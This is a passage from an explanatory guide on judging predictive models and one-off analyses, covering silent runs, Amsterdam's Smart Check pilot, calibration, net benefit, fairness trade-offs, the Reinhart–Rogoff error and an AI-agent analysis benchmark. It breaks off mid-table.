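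Hiding the scores also prevents the kind of distortion that may have affected the comparison of deterioration alerts. Wong, Currey and colleagues had the same problem because they studied the second version after staff had begun to see its alerts. Their definition of sepsis depended partly on doctors' orders for antibiotics and laboratory cultures, which the alerts could have prompted. Recorded sepsis rates didn't change after the new version was introduced, which makes a large distortion less likely. The researchers said that running both versions silently would have been ideal, but the hospitals depended on the alerts for patient care.

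Van Calster and colleagues cite a rule of thumb that a silent run needs at least 100 to 200 cases in the rarer outcome group. If 2% of ward patients deteriorate, that means following 5,000 to 10,000 patients. A small hospital might need years to see that many and might do better to pool its results with similar hospitals. A silent run of any length cannot show how nurses will respond to alerts, or whether they will keep responding after many false ones.

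### A live pilot: Amsterdam's Smart Check

In a live pilot, staff act on the model's results for a limited time. In 2023, Amsterdam piloted Smart Check, a model for deciding which welfare applications to investigate.

Caseworkers in Amsterdam look for welfare applications that may contain errors and send them to investigators, who can demand bank statements, summon applicants and visit their homes. More than half of these investigations find no wrongdoing. Smart Check, a predictive model, was meant to take over the first screening, send fewer people to investigators and find a higher share of faulty applications. Pulitzer Center's *Inside Amsterdam's High-Stakes Experiment To Create Fair Welfare AI* (2025) reports that the city began designing Smart Check in 2019 and expected it to save €2.4 million a year.

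The city designed the model carefully. The model used 15 characteristics, including an applicant's assets and previous benefits, and left out gender, nationality and age. The city chose a method whose workings staff could inspect, carried out a human rights assessment and sought advice from outside experts, including the consulting firm Deloitte. A council of 15 people representing welfare recipients persuaded the city to drop some variables but remained opposed to the project, and in March 2022 the council told the city to stop, arguing that such a system was disproportionate when only about 3% of applications were fraudulent.

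The training data had two weaknesses. The model learned from 3,400 past investigations, so any prejudice in the caseworkers' earlier choices could carry over. In addition, Lighthouse Reports' *Amsterdam spent years trying to build an unbiased welfare fraud algorithm* points out that more than half of the training cases were labelled "investigation worthy", whereas caseworkers flagged only about 7% of the people they dealt with.

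For its first bias test, the city ran the model on applications from April 2021 to March 2022. Investigators rechecked the applications it flagged, with no consequences for the applicants. The city measured fairness by the share of each group that the model wrongly flagged, one of several measures that can conflict with each other. By that measure, the model was 30% more likely to wrongly flag people without Dutch citizenship than Dutch citizens, and almost twice as likely to wrongly flag people with a non-Western nationality as those with a Western one. It was also 14% more likely to wrongly flag men than women. The city checked its caseworkers in the same way, which few organisations do, and found that they were instead more likely to wrongly flag women and Dutch nationals.

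The data scientists then reweighted the training data. Among past cases that had deserved investigation, they gave less weight to non-Western applicants and more to Western applicants. They did the reverse for cases that had not deserved investigation. This weakened the link the model had learned between a migration background and a faulty application. Afterwards, the model wrongly flagged almost the same share of people in both groups. Internal tests also showed that it was 20% more accurate than caseworkers. According to *Researchworthiness*, the city's entry in the Dutch Algorithm Register, the model could judge applications better than staff and treated groups more equally on almost all sensitive characteristics.

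The pilot, which covered nearly 1,600 real applications over a few months in mid-2023, contradicted both statements. The model flagged more people than caseworkers would have and was no better at finding applications that deserved a closer look. The bias had also returned in the opposite direction, with the model now 22% more likely to wrongly flag women than men, and more likely to wrongly flag Dutch applicants than others.

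Lighthouse Reports suspects that the city set the threshold too low, which would be unsurprising for a model trained on data full of suspicious cases. Raising the threshold would have reduced the excess flags, but the reversed bias is harder to explain. Chance may have played a part. If half of the 1,600 applicants were women and the model wrongly flagged 15% of the men, it would have wrongly flagged 120 men and about 146 women. A gap that large would appear by chance roughly one time in twelve.

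The two journalistic accounts disagree about whether the pilot had a proper comparison. The Pulitzer Center reports that a human reviewed the same applications, while Lighthouse Reports says the model fully replaced the old screening, so the city could no longer compare the two. The register describes an enforcement officer checking the applications the model had flagged, which may be the review the Pulitzer Center means. An officer who sees only flagged applications, and knows the model flagged them, does not provide an independent comparison.

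In November 2023 Rutger Groot Wassink, the city official responsible for social affairs, ended the pilot. He later told the council that he would have found it very hard to justify an algorithm with so much bias. The project's manager had wanted about another year of tests, but accepted that the city could not say for certain that the model did not discriminate. The city put the cost at about €500,000, plus €35,000 for Deloitte. One of the data scientists later pointed out that stopping meant going back to caseworkers whose decisions the city's own analysis had found to be biased.

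The pilot was useful because it exposed the faults after 1,600 applications rather than after years of use. The city could have found some of those faults without exposing anyone to an unnecessary investigation. Neither journalistic account describes a silent run of the reweighted model on new applications before the pilot began. Running it alongside the caseworkers for three months, with its flags hidden, would have shown that it flagged too many people. The city's records were also incomplete, and it could not recreate its original division between training and test data when the journalists asked it to repeat parts of its analysis.

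### A randomised trial

None of the tests so far can show that the alert saves lives. If deaths fall after the hospital switches it on, the cause may be a mild winter or extra nurses. A randomised trial assigns the alert to wards or patients by chance, so other influences tend to affect both groups equally. A clear difference in deaths is then probably due to the alert and the staff's response to it.

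Trials that test whether an alert reduces deaths are rare because they need so many patients. Suppose that 1% of ward patients die and the alert would prevent one death in five. A trial would need about 35,000 patients in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, and more if it randomised whole wards. Researchers often measure something that changes sooner. Wong, Currey and colleagues cite a randomised trial of a sepsis alert in an emergency department that measured how promptly patients received antibiotics. Faster antibiotics are a good sign, but they don't show that fewer patients died. The study by Wong, Currey and colleagues was large, but it was not designed to find out whether the Epic model affects mortality.

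Whether the hospital needs a trial depends on what the alert will do. If it prompts someone to visit a patient, a silent run followed by a closely watched pilot is probably enough. If it triggers a standing order to give fluids and antibiotics, the hospital should want the kind of evidence it would expect for a new drug. Even then, a trial shows only what happened with one version of the software, at the hospitals that took part, with the staff they had.

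### Two checklists for reading the evidence

A hospital that receives a study from a supplier needs to know whether the study is complete and whether it is sound. Medical researchers have written a separate checklist for each question.

The *TRIPOD+AI statement* (Collins, Moons and colleagues, 2024) lists 27 items that a complete report on developing or testing a prediction model should contain. They include the intended users and purpose, the source and dates of the data, the exact definition of the outcome, the treatment of missing data and the reasons for the sample size. The report should also describe any differences between the development and test data, give performance with margins of uncertainty for important groups of patients, and state who funded the work. It should provide the full model so that others can test it, or state any restrictions on access.

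Missing details can prevent others from testing a model. *External validation of prognostic models predicting pre-eclampsia*, a study of a dangerous complication of pregnancy, found 131 published models but could test only 24, partly because the original reports were too poor. Yet a report can satisfy every item in TRIPOD+AI and still describe a bad study, because reporting leakage honestly does not remove it. Collins and colleagues say that their checklist does not measure quality.

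PROBAST+AI (Moons, Damen and colleagues, 2025), the updated version of PROBAST, is a tool for assessing predictive models. It has 16 questions about how developers built a model and 18 about how researchers tested it. Both sets cover the participants and data sources, the predictors (the model's inputs), the outcome and the analysis. *Explainable and Interpretable AI for Voice and Speech Analysis in Clinical Care*, a review that used the tool, explains that the predictor questions cover whether the inputs would be available when the model is used, and the analysis questions cover leakage and overfitting.

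According to *Perinatal Mental Health Detection and Prediction Using Mobile Sensing Data*, reviewers rate each of the four areas low, high or unclear, and one high rating makes the overall risk of bias high. A reviewer who applied PROBAST+AI to the developer's figures for the first Epic model would probably have questioned the antibiotic orders in the predictors area and the billing codes in the outcome area. Reviewers separately judge whether a study fits their own patients and purpose, because even a flawless study of emergency patients may be of little use to a general ward.

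A manager needs help to complete PROBAST+AI, but can ask for an assessment by someone who does not work for the supplier and read the reasons for any high or unclear rating. Both checklists are for healthcare, but a bank or a city government could use most of the questions and replace those about patients and treatment. Other checklists cover the later tests: DECIDE-AI for early use with real patients and CONSORT-AI for reports of randomised trials.

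### Whether any model is "validated"

Van Calster and colleagues argue that no prediction model is ever truly validated. Hospitals differ in their patients and in how their staff and equipment measure things, and both change over time. A single external validation therefore shows only how a model performed in one place at one time, and even good results from dozens of places would not guarantee good results in the next one.

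One objection is that this standard for validation is too strict. People reasonably call a drug or a bridge tested even though no test guarantees how it will perform everywhere and forever. If validation means gathering enough evidence for a stated use, a hospital can validate a model for its own wards this year. Van Calster and colleagues nearly accept this when they say a good result can show that a model's risk estimates were appropriate in the setting where researchers tested it. Some findings also hold across settings or over time. The second Epic model beat the first at all four health systems, and EuroSCORE kept ranking patients about equally well for a decade.

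*Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* warns that readers may mistake "validated" for approval to use a model in clinical practice. The word can refer to very different amounts of evidence, and a buyer can't learn from it where or when the model was tested. *Risk of bias and applicability of prediction models*, a review of seven models for a complication of kidney dialysis, found that either one or three had been externally validated, depending on the definition. None had been tested on new patients as they arrived or studied for its effect on patients. The Epic results show why it matters where a model is tested, since the same product needed a threshold of 14 in one health system and 37 in another.

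A decision-maker should therefore ask the supplier to replace the word with a statement of what happened. For the deterioration alert, it might read:

> Version 2.1, with the alert threshold set at 60, ran silently for 10,000 adults on general wards at two district hospitals from January to June 2026. Hospital staff with no ties to the supplier counted the outcomes. The alert caught 160 of the 200 patients who deteriorated (93 of 111 at one hospital, 67 of 89 at the other) and raised 980 false alerts.

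The manager can compare this with the hospital's own intended-use sentence. If the hospital plans to install version 3, set the alert at 50 or include emergency patients, the figures were measured for a different use, and the supplier needs to show why they should still apply. If everything matches, a silent run on the hospital's wards is still worthwhile, because its patients and equipment were not part of the test. The hospital should also write down what would make the result outdated, such as a software update, a new laboratory analyser or a change in how often nurses do their rounds.

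## Reading error rates, calibration and uncertainty

The silent run gave the hospital four counts: 160 deteriorating patients who set off an alert, 40 who did not, 980 false alerts, and 8,820 patients who stayed well and had no alert. A supplier can correctly calculate a dozen percentages from these counts, but only some help the hospital decide whether to use the alert. The hospital also has to choose how many wasted responses it will accept to catch one deteriorating patient.

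### Accuracy and AUC

Because only 2% of these patients deteriorate, a model that never raised an alert would be 98% accurate, compared with 89.8% for the real one. Accuracy counts every error equally, and the real model makes 1,020 errors (980 false alerts and 40 misses), while the model that never alerts makes 200, all misses. Comparing them by accuracy would make sense only if sending a nurse to a healthy patient did as much harm as missing a sick one. *Artificial intelligence in cardiovascular medicine*, a guide for clinicians and researchers, gives the same warning about screening for rare conditions.

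Some suppliers quote balanced accuracy instead, which is the average of sensitivity and specificity. By this measure the alert scores 85% and the model that finds nobody scores 50%. These scores look more sensible, but balanced accuracy treats a missed patient as exactly 49 times as bad as a false alert, because one extra catch raises sensitivity by 1/200 and one extra false alert lowers specificity by 1/9,800. That ratio comes from how rare deterioration is, and nobody at the hospital chose it. Van Calster, Collins and colleagues (2024), in *Performance evaluation of predictive AI models to support medical decisions*, argue that a cutoff should be chosen for medical reasons, and that sensitivity and specificity are almost never equally important in medicine.

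AUC measures only how well a model ranks patients. Van Calster and colleagues point out that dividing all of a model's probabilities by 100 would leave its AUC unchanged, even though patients in great danger would then appear safe. They add that no AUC is high enough to show that a model is useful, because AUC doesn't account for the consequences of errors.

### Whether a 30% risk means 30%

Suppose the software also shows each patient's estimated risk of deteriorating within 24 hours. Calibration is agreement between predicted probabilities like these and how often the predicted events happen. With a well-calibrated model, about 30 of every 100 patients given a 30% risk will deteriorate. The hospital can check this by sorting the 10,000 patients by predicted risk and counting what happened in each group:

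| Average predicted risk | Patients | Deteriorations predicted | Deteriorations observed | Observed rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.2% | 7,560 | 15 | 14 | 0.2% |
| 2% | 1,300 | 26 | 26 | 2% |
| 10% | 740 | 74 | 75 | 10% |
| 30% | 300 | 90 | 45 | 15% |
| 60% | 100 | 60 | 40 | 40% |
| All patients: 2.7% | 10,000 | 265 | 200 | 2% |

The 10%, 30% and 60% groups are the 1,140 patients who set off an alert. The estimates are about right up to 10% and too high above that. When the nurse sees 30% on the screen, only 15% of patients in that group deteriorated. Yet the model ranks patients well, with an AUC of about 0.91 across the five groups. If the supplier corrected the display to show 15% and 40% instead of 30% and 60%, the AUC would not change, because the patients would be in the same order.

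The same thing happens with real models. ADNEX estimates the probability that an ovarian tumour is malignant, which helps surgeons choose between a conservative operation and a more extensive one. In a test on 894 women, it also had an AUC of 0.91. But 434 of the women had malignant tumours, 23% more than its probabilities implied. ADNEX underestimated the risk across almost the whole range.

The simplest calibration check compares the total number of predicted deteriorations with the number observed, here 265 and 200. A model that gave every patient a 2% risk would pass that check but would not help nurses identify the patients at higher risk. A table like the one above shows which estimates are too high and which are too low. A calibration plot graphs the same information and depends less on an arbitrary choice of groups. The hospital should ask for the plot rather than a statement that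 a statistical test found "no significant miscalibration", because a small study may have had too few patients to detect it.

The strictest standard requires the predicted and observed rates to match for every combination of patient characteristics. Van Calster and colleagues consider this unachievable in practice. Even if exactly 30% of the patients in the 30% group had deteriorated, the group might have contained 150 frail patients with a risk of 45% and 150 sturdier ones with a risk of 15%. A calibrated 30% is therefore accurate for the group as a whole, and a nurse who has information about a patient that the model does not use may have good reason to judge that patient's risk to be higher or lower.

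Poor calibration is often easier to fix than poor ranking. Statisticians can adjust the probabilities to fit local results, a step called recalibration. When Van Calster and colleagues did this for ADNEX, the predicted and observed totals matched and the AUC did not change. Such a correction can go out of date, as the growing overestimates from EuroSCORE showed.

Good calibration is also weaker evidence once staff are using the model. Van Amsterdam, van Geloven and colleagues (2025) show that a deployed model can have good calibration or good discrimination (the ability to rank patients by risk) and still harm patients through self-fulfilling prophecies. For example, if doctors stop offering intensive care to patients with a low predicted chance of survival, more of them will die. The deaths will make the model look accurate, even if intensive care would have saved some of those patients.

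### The risk at which acting becomes worthwhile

With the invented harm rates, the standing order for fluids and antibiotics would break even if about 17% of alerts were true. Every response has such a break-even risk, *t*, above which acting is expected to do more good than harm. At *t*, *t* × benefit = (1 − *t*) × harm, so the harm of acting unnecessarily is *t*/(1 − *t*) times the benefit of acting when needed. If *t* is 10%, the harm is one-ninth of the benefit, and the hospital will accept up to nine false alerts for each true one.

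Net benefit uses this ratio to combine true and false alerts in a single figure:

> Net benefit = TP/N − (FP/N) × *t*/(1 − *t*)

TP is the number of true alerts (true positives), FP the number of false alerts (false positives) and N the number of patients. Acting on nobody always has a net benefit of zero. With the alert's cutoff fixed, so that it flags the same 1,140 patients each time, the results are:

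| Break-even risk *t* | False alerts accepted per true alert | Net benefit of the alert | Net benefit of acting on everyone |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 99 | +0.0150 | +0.0101 |
| 10% | 9 | +0.0051 | −0.0889 |
| 20% | 4 | −0.0085 | −0.2250 |

For a response with a break-even risk of 10%, the 980 false alerts cancel out about 109 of the 160 true ones. The remaining 51 make the alert worth using, since it is as valuable as one that caught 51 deteriorating patients in 10,000 with no false alerts. At a break-even risk of 20%, the same false alerts cancel out 245 true ones, more than the 160 the alert produced, so the hospital would do better to switch it off.

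Readers can also judge whether a model is worth using without a formula. *Why decision curves go above or below treat-all and treat-none* (Hoessly, 2026) shows that using a model is better than acting on nobody only if its positive predictive value is above the break-even risk *t*, and better than acting on everyone only if the event rate among unflagged patients is below *t*. The alert's positive predictive value is 14%, and 40 of the 8,860 unflagged patients (0.45%) deteriorated. The alert is therefore worth using for any response with a break-even risk between 0.45% and 14%. A quick visit from a nurse probably falls in that range, but the standing order, with a break-even risk of about 17%, is above it.

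A supplier can't set *t*, because it depends on what the hospital will do and how its clinicians and patients weigh the consequences. *Evaluating utility of clinical prediction models* (Millard, Sperrin and colleagues, 2025) contrasts preventive drugs, whose fairly small harms justify a low value, with major cancer surgery, which needs a higher one. Reasonable people also disagree about the same treatment. Clinicians from several countries gave break-even risks from 5% to 40% for the more extensive ovarian operation. A hospital can ask its senior staff how many unnecessary treatments they would accept for each necessary one. If the answers range from four to nine, *t* is between 10% and 20%, and this alert can't be recommended at every value in that range.

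A decision curve is a graph of net benefit over a range of values of *t*. Readers should compare strategies at the same *t*, not the height of the curve at different values. As Millard and colleagues explain, the value given to a false alert changes with *t*, so net benefits at different thresholds are comparable only under specific assumptions.

Net benefit also shows the harm from poor calibration. Suppose a treatment has a break-even risk of 25%, and the hospital gives it to everyone whose displayed risk is 25% or more. This includes the 30% and 60% groups, which together have 400 patients, of whom 85 (21%) deteriorate. That is below the break-even risk, so the net benefit is negative, at −0.002. After recalibration, the two groups' displayed risks would be 15% and 40%, and the hospital would treat only the 100 patients in the higher group. Of these, 40 would deteriorate, so the net benefit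 would be +0.002. Recalibration would turn a harmful policy into a useful one without changing the AUC.

The formula assumes that staff respond to every alert, and it leaves out the price of the software and the chance that nurses will start to ignore alerts after many false ones. The hospital should still consider these factors.

### How much the figures could vary by chance

The alert caught 160 of 200 deteriorating patients, but with a different 200 it might have caught 150 or 168. A 95% confidence interval gives a range of values compatible with the results. If researchers repeated a study many times, about 95% of the intervals calculated this way would contain the true value. The 95% interval is 74% to 85% for 160 of 200 cases and 58% to 92% for 16 of 20. A supplier who reports catching 20 of 20 cases has not shown perfect sensitivity, because the true figure could still be as low as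 84%.

The number of cases matters here, not the number of patients. Each percentage has its own denominator, so one study of 10,000 people can be precise about one figure and vague about another:

| Measure | Counts | Result | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity | 160 of 200 | 80% | 74% to 85% |
| Specificity | 8,820 of 9,800 | 90% | 89.4% to 90.6% |
| Positive predictive value | 160 of 1,140 | 14% | 12% to 16% |

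Halving the width of an interval requires about four times as many cases. To measure a sensitivity of 80% to within three percentage points, the hospital would need about 680 deteriorating patients, which at a rate of 2% means following about 34,000 people. The hospital needs less precision than that to show that the alert meets the 70% pass mark.

The hospital can also compare the break-even risk with the interval for positive predictive value, 12% to 16%. The whole interval is above 10% and below 17%, so the hospital can be fairly confident that the alert helps if the break-even risk is 10% and harms if it is 17%. A break-even risk of 15% would fall inside the interval, and the hospital could not tell from the study whether the alert helps or harms.

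Statisticians disagree about whether to put confidence intervals on net benefit. Van Calster and colleagues recommend intervals for other measures where possible but say that using them for net benefit contradicts the principles of decision analysis. On this view, someone who has to choose today should take the option with the best expected result, even if the advantage is uncertain. Hoessly recommends showing the uncertainty, since an observed net benefit varies from sample to sample like any other statistic. Both positions are reasonable because they apply to different decisions. A hospital that must decide now whether to use or drop the alert can go by the best estimate, but one that could run the silent test for another six months needs to know how likely more data are to change the decision.

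In *Why almost all ML models for medicine are wrong*, a June 2026 editorial, Cabitza, Jurman and colleagues complain that researchers usually report results as single numbers, often to two or three decimal places, with no interval. A non-specialist can easily spot a missing interval. A narrow interval can still mislead, because it accounts only for chance. The Michigan study of the first Epic sepsis model found a sensitivity of 33% among 2,552 cases, which gives an interval of about 31% to 35%. That interval is a poor guide to sensitivity at another hospital or under another definition of sepsis.

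### When groups have different base rates

A good overall result can hide a poor one for some patients, so the hospital should ask for results by age, sex, ethnicity and any other characteristic that might matter. Interpreting them is harder than it looks. Suppose the alert has the same sensitivity and specificity for younger and older patients, but older patients deteriorate twice as often:

| | Younger patients | Older patients |
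|---|---|---|
| Patients | 10,000 | 10,000 |
| Deteriorate (base rate) | 200 (2%) | 400 (4%) |
| True alerts | 160 | 320 |
| False alerts | 980 | 960 |
| Sensitivity | 80% | 80% |
| Specificity | 90% | 90% |
| Positive predictive value | 14% | 25% |

The error rates are equal, but an alert for an older patient is much more likely to be right. Suppose the developer makes alerts equally reliable by raising the positive predictive value for younger patients to 25%. If the alert still catches 160 younger patients who become ill, it can raise only 480 false alerts for that group. Among patients who stay well, 4.9% of younger patients and 10% of older patients would then get a false alert, so equalizing the predictive values makes the false-alert rates unequal.

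No amount of technical skill gets round this. Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, sets out the relationship:

> False positive rate = *p*/(1 − *p*) × (1 − PPV)/PPV × sensitivity

Here *p* is the base rate, PPV is the positive predictive value and the false positive rate is 1 minus specificity. If two groups have the same PPV and sensitivity but different base rates, the formula gives them different false positive rates, unless the model makes no false alerts or misses every true case.

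The result explained a public argument about COMPAS, the tool for predicting reoffending. The news organisation ProPublica reported that Black defendants who did not reoffend were nearly twice as likely as white defendants who did not reoffend to have been rated high risk. Northpointe, which developed COMPAS, replied that a high-risk rating was equally likely to be right for both groups. Chouldechova examined 6,150 defendants in Broward County, Florida, and found that both sides had described the data correctly. The recorded reoffending rate was 51% among Black defendants and 39% among white defendants. If a tool had equal predictive value and equal sensitivity for both groups, those base rates would make its false positive rate about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants.

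Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, proved a similar result for probabilities without a cutoff. They considered three conditions: the scores are calibrated within each group, people who have the event receive the same average score in both groups, and people who do not have the event also receive the same average score in both groups. All three can hold only if the groups have equal base rates or the model predicts perfectly.

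A little algebra shows why the conditions conflict. Let *x* be the average score of people who have the event and *y* the average score of those who do not, with both the same in every group. In a group with base rate *p*, the average score is *px* + (1 − *p*)*y*. Calibration requires this average to equal *p*, so *y* = *p*(1 − *x* + *y*). For that to be true at both 2% and 4%, *y* must be 0 and *x* must be 1, which means the model gives a score of 1 to everyone who has the event and 0 to everyone else. Kleinberg and colleagues also show that the three conditions can hold approximately only when the base rates are nearly equal or prediction is nearly perfect. The theorem applies to human judges too, so going back to human judgment does not remove the conflict.

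### Who chooses, and how

Neither paper says which condition to give up. Kleinberg and colleagues say they do not intend to recommend one, and Chouldechova describes fairness as a social and ethical concept rather than a statistical one. The choice therefore belongs, within legal limits, to the people accountable for the decision, such as a hospital board, a court or a city council. Developers should show them how each option would affect each group. If nobody makes the choice openly, the developer makes it by default when deciding what to optimise.

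To choose which measure to check, a decision-maker can start with what happens to people after the model flags them. If a flag leads to detention or an investigation, those flagged by mistake are wronged most. That is a reason to compare false positive rates, as Amsterdam did with Smart Check. If a flag brings help, as it does on the ward, sensitivity matters more because the people most wronged are those the model misses. If staff read the percentage, it should mean the same thing for every patient, which requires calibration within each group.

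Equal performance across groups may also be the wrong target. Matos, Van Calster and colleagues (2025), in *Critical Appraisal of Fairness Metrics in Clinical Predictive AI*, argue for a minimum acceptable performance in every group rather than equal figures at all costs. A hospital could equalise sensitivity by making the alert worse for the group it serves best, which would help nobody. Under a minimum standard, the hospital would instead require at least 70% sensitivity and a positive net benefit for both younger and older patients. At a break-even risk of 10%, the alert in the table meets that standard for both groups. At 20%, its net benefit is +0.008 for older patients and −0.0085 for younger ones, so the hospital should not use it for younger patients without raising the cutoff.

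Few published fairness measures directly assess whether a model leads to better clinical decisions. Matos and colleagues found 62 measures in 41 studies, and only one, subgroup net benefit, did this. They recommend a calibration plot for each group, which researchers seldom provide. *Towards Clinical AI Fairness* (2024), another review, counted 184 uses of measures that compare a model's performance between groups, but found that only nine assessments considered calibration.

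Error rates are also harder to estimate for small groups. If a minority group makes up a tenth of the hospital's patients and deteriorates at the usual rate, only 20 of the 200 cases will come from it. That is too few to tell whether the alert meets the 70% minimum, even if its measured sensitivity is 80%. For older women in the same minority, there might be only five cases. The hospital could pool data with other hospitals or keep counting cases after installation, but it should not treat the lack of a clear difference between groups as proof that the alert works equally well for everyone.

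All these comparisons also depend on recording the right outcome. Matos and colleagues cite a US model that underestimated the health needs of Black patients because it used the cost of their care as a stand-in for need. Black patients had poorer access to care, so their costs understated how ill they were. A calibration plot comparing predicted and actual costs could have looked excellent for both groups. Similarly, some of the difference between groups in the reoffending rates recorded in the COMPAS data may reflect policing.

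### Which measures to ask for

Van Calster and colleagues published the final version of their guidance, *Evaluation of performance measures in predictive artificial intelligence models*, in *The Lancet Digital Health* in December 2025. It assesses 32 performance measures for medical models that estimate the probability of a yes-or-no outcome, using two criteria. First, a measure should be "proper", meaning that, on average, a model with the wrong probabilities cannot score better than one with the right ones. Second, it should either describe statistical performance alone or properly account for the consequences of errors. Seventeen measures meet both criteria, 14 meet one, and only the F1 score meets neither. The F1 score, which is popular in machine learning, combines sensitivity with positive predictive value and ignores the patients a model correctly leaves unflagged.

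The recalibration of ADNEX shows why the first criterion matters. With a cutoff of 10%, the corrected model flagged 13 more women with cancer and 105 more without it. Its accuracy fell from 79% to 69% and its F1 score from 0.82 to 0.76, so a buyer comparing the two versions by accuracy would have chosen the original, even though the corrected model's probabilities were closer to the truth. At that cutoff, a missed cancer counts as much as nine unnecessary operations, so the 13 extra cancers detected slightly outweigh the 105 extra false alarms, and net benefit rose from 0.443 to 0.444.

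Van Calster and colleagues recommend that every study report four things:

- the AUC
- a calibration plot
- a measure of clinical usefulness, such as net benefit with a decision curve
- a graph showing the spread of predicted risks among people who had the event and people who did not

They advise against accuracy, balanced accuracy and F1. Studies may also report sensitivity with specificity, or positive with negative predictive value (the share of unflagged people who do not have the event), but only in pairs and in addition to the four. A hospital whose supplier provides alerts without probabilities can't draw a calibration plot. It should ask for the probabilities, but if the supplier refuses, it can still calculate net benefit from the numbers of true and false alerts.

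Some researchers dissent, mostly about AUC. Cabitza and colleagues call the overall AUC misleading because it treats every cutoff as equally relevant, including many that no doctor would use. They would select models by an AUC limited to the relevant range of cutoffs, or by average net benefit over that range. Other researchers object to AUC when events are rare and prefer the area under the precision-recall curve, which plots positive predictive value against sensitivity. Van Calster and colleagues reply that AUC has a clear meaning as a measure of ranking and was never meant to measure the consequences of errors. They advise against both the limited AUC and the area under the precision-recall curve because these mix ranking with usefulness without properly accounting for those consequences.

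Both sides want calibration and net benefit reported, and Cabitza and colleagues sensibly add that calibration matters most near the cutoff that staff will use. Averaging net benefit is harder to defend, because Millard and colleagues found that such averages need specific assumptions or custom weights. The dispute matters most to developers choosing between models before they know how anyone will use them. The hospital already knows what its nurses will do when an alert appears, so it can compare the model's net benefit with that of NEWS at its own break-even risk, on the same patients.

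## Checking a one-off analysis, including one written by an AI system

Unlike the deterioration alert, a one-off analysis has no record of hits and misses. Suppose an analyst studies night staffing and reports that one more nurse per ward would prevent 12 deaths a year. If the board hires the nurses, deaths may change for other reasons, and if it doesn't, nobody will learn what would have happened. The analyst's earlier studies are some evidence of skill, but they used different data and assumptions.

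The board therefore has to look at how the analyst reached the number. Five things can replace a track record:

- A question fixed in advance: the analyst writes down the outcome, the wards, the dates and the method before seeing any results, which makes it harder to search for a convenient answer.
- Traceable sources: a reader can follow every borrowed fact to a document or dataset and open it.
- Code that reruns: someone else can run the analyst's program on the analyst's data and get 12 again.
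- Recomputation: a second analyst works out the answer from the original data without copying the program.
- Results under other reasonable choices: the analyst shows what happens to the 12 if, for example, the study counts deaths within 30 days instead of deaths in hospital.

### The Reinhart and Rogoff spreadsheet

In *Growth in a Time of Debt* (2010), the economists Carmen Reinhart and Kenneth Rogoff compared growth in 20 advanced economies from 1946 to 2009. They reported average growth of −0.1% a year when public debt was above 90% of national income, and at least 2.8% at lower levels of debt. Politicians in Europe and the United States cited the result when arguing for spending cuts.

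Thomas Herndon, a graduate student at the University of Massachusetts Amherst, tried to reproduce the figure from public data and failed. Reinhart and Rogoff then sent him their spreadsheet. In *Does High Public Debt Consistently Stifle Economic Growth?* (2013), Herndon, Ash and Pollin reported three main problems. A formula stopped five rows early, leaving out Australia, Austria, Belgium, Canada and Denmark. The calculation omitted some early postwar years for Australia, Canada and New Zealand, and it gave every country equal weight regardless of how many years its debt had exceeded 90% of GDP.

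The omitted years and the equal weighting of countries compounded each other's effect. Only one high-debt year remained for New Zealand, 1951, when its economy shrank by 7.6%. That year counted as much as the United Kingdom's 19 high-debt years, when growth averaged 2.4%. With the omitted years restored, New Zealand's average was 2.6%, which would raise the average of the seven countries in the calculation by about 1.5 percentage points. The row error, which got most of the publicity, accounted for only 0.3 points. After all the corrections, growth averaged 2.2% when debt was above 90% of GDP.

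Reinhart and Rogoff acknowledged the row error but defended the equal weights, and pointed out that growth was still lower in the high-debt group. Recomputing the result had distinguished a clear error from a choice that economists could argue about. Rerunning the original spreadsheet would have revealed neither, because it would have given −0.1% every time. Recomputation could not show whether debt slows growth or slow growth increases debt, which a minister considering cuts would need to know.

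### Twenty-nine answers from the same football data

Competent analysts who make no mistakes can still disagree. In *Many Analysts, One Data Set* (Silberzahn, Uhlmann and colleagues, 2018), 29 teams analysed the same data to test whether football referees were more likely to give red cards to dark-skinned players than to light-skinned ones. The teams reported odds ratios, where 1 means no difference and 2 means the odds of a red card are twice as high for dark-skinned players.

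The teams' answers ranged from 0.89 to 2.93, with a median of 1.31. Twenty teams found a statistically significant effect against dark-skinned players and nine found no significant effect. Between them, the teams adjusted for 21 different combinations of factors, such as a player's position or league. According to the Association for Psychological Science's *How Researchers Can Find Different Results Using the Same Data*, the analysts reviewed one another's methods before the final reports, so the spread remained after expert criticism.

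The teams disagreed less than the range of their estimates suggests, because none found a significant effect in the opposite direction, and failing to find an effect is not evidence that there is none. But a football association that had hired one team would have received only one answer, with a confidence interval that did not reflect how much the other 28 teams' answers varied.

The problem also occurs outside football. *Investigating the analytical robustness of the social and behavioural sciences* (2026) took one claim from each of 100 published studies and had at least five people reanalyse the data for each. The Max Planck Institute's *Felix Rusche contributed as an analyst to a large-scale international replication study* reports a total of 457 analysts and 504 reanalyses. Only 34% of the reanalyses gave the same result as the original, within a set tolerance. A result outside the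 tolerance could still support the original conclusion, so this does not mean that two-thirds of the claims were false.

The hospital board can ask for the staffing estimate to be recalculated using several alternative analysis choices, selected before anyone sees the results. If the estimates range from 9 to 14 deaths prevented, the board can probably make the same decision whichever is right. If they range from −3 to 20, it should not rely on the estimate of 12. Trying every reasonable combination of choices, known as multiverse analysis, used to be too expensive for most organisations. One such project in finance took 343 researchers the equivalent of 27 years of work.

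### How often AI analysts get the task right

AI agents have made one-off analyses much cheaper. An agent is a language model that can write and run code, look at the output and continue until it has an answer. A decision-maker may receive its report directly or through a consultant. Existing rules may offer little help in checking it, since the US bank regulators' 2026 guidance does not cover generative AI.

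*Argo-Bench* (Tomitsuka, Raayatsanati and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on 210 tasks at a simulated New York food delivery company with records in 235 linked tables. The tasks included forecasting costs, finding fraud and deciding where to cut bonuses. The researchers knew the right answers because they had built the simulation. They counted a task as solved if the model scored at least 95 out of 100.

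| Model | Tasks solved | Average score | Average cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 34.8% | 59.5 | $4.71 |
| Claude Sonnet 5.5 | 28.6% | 51.8 | $3.74 |
| GPT-6 Astra | 27.6% | 51.8 | $2.71 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 24.8% | 49.5 | $0.49 |

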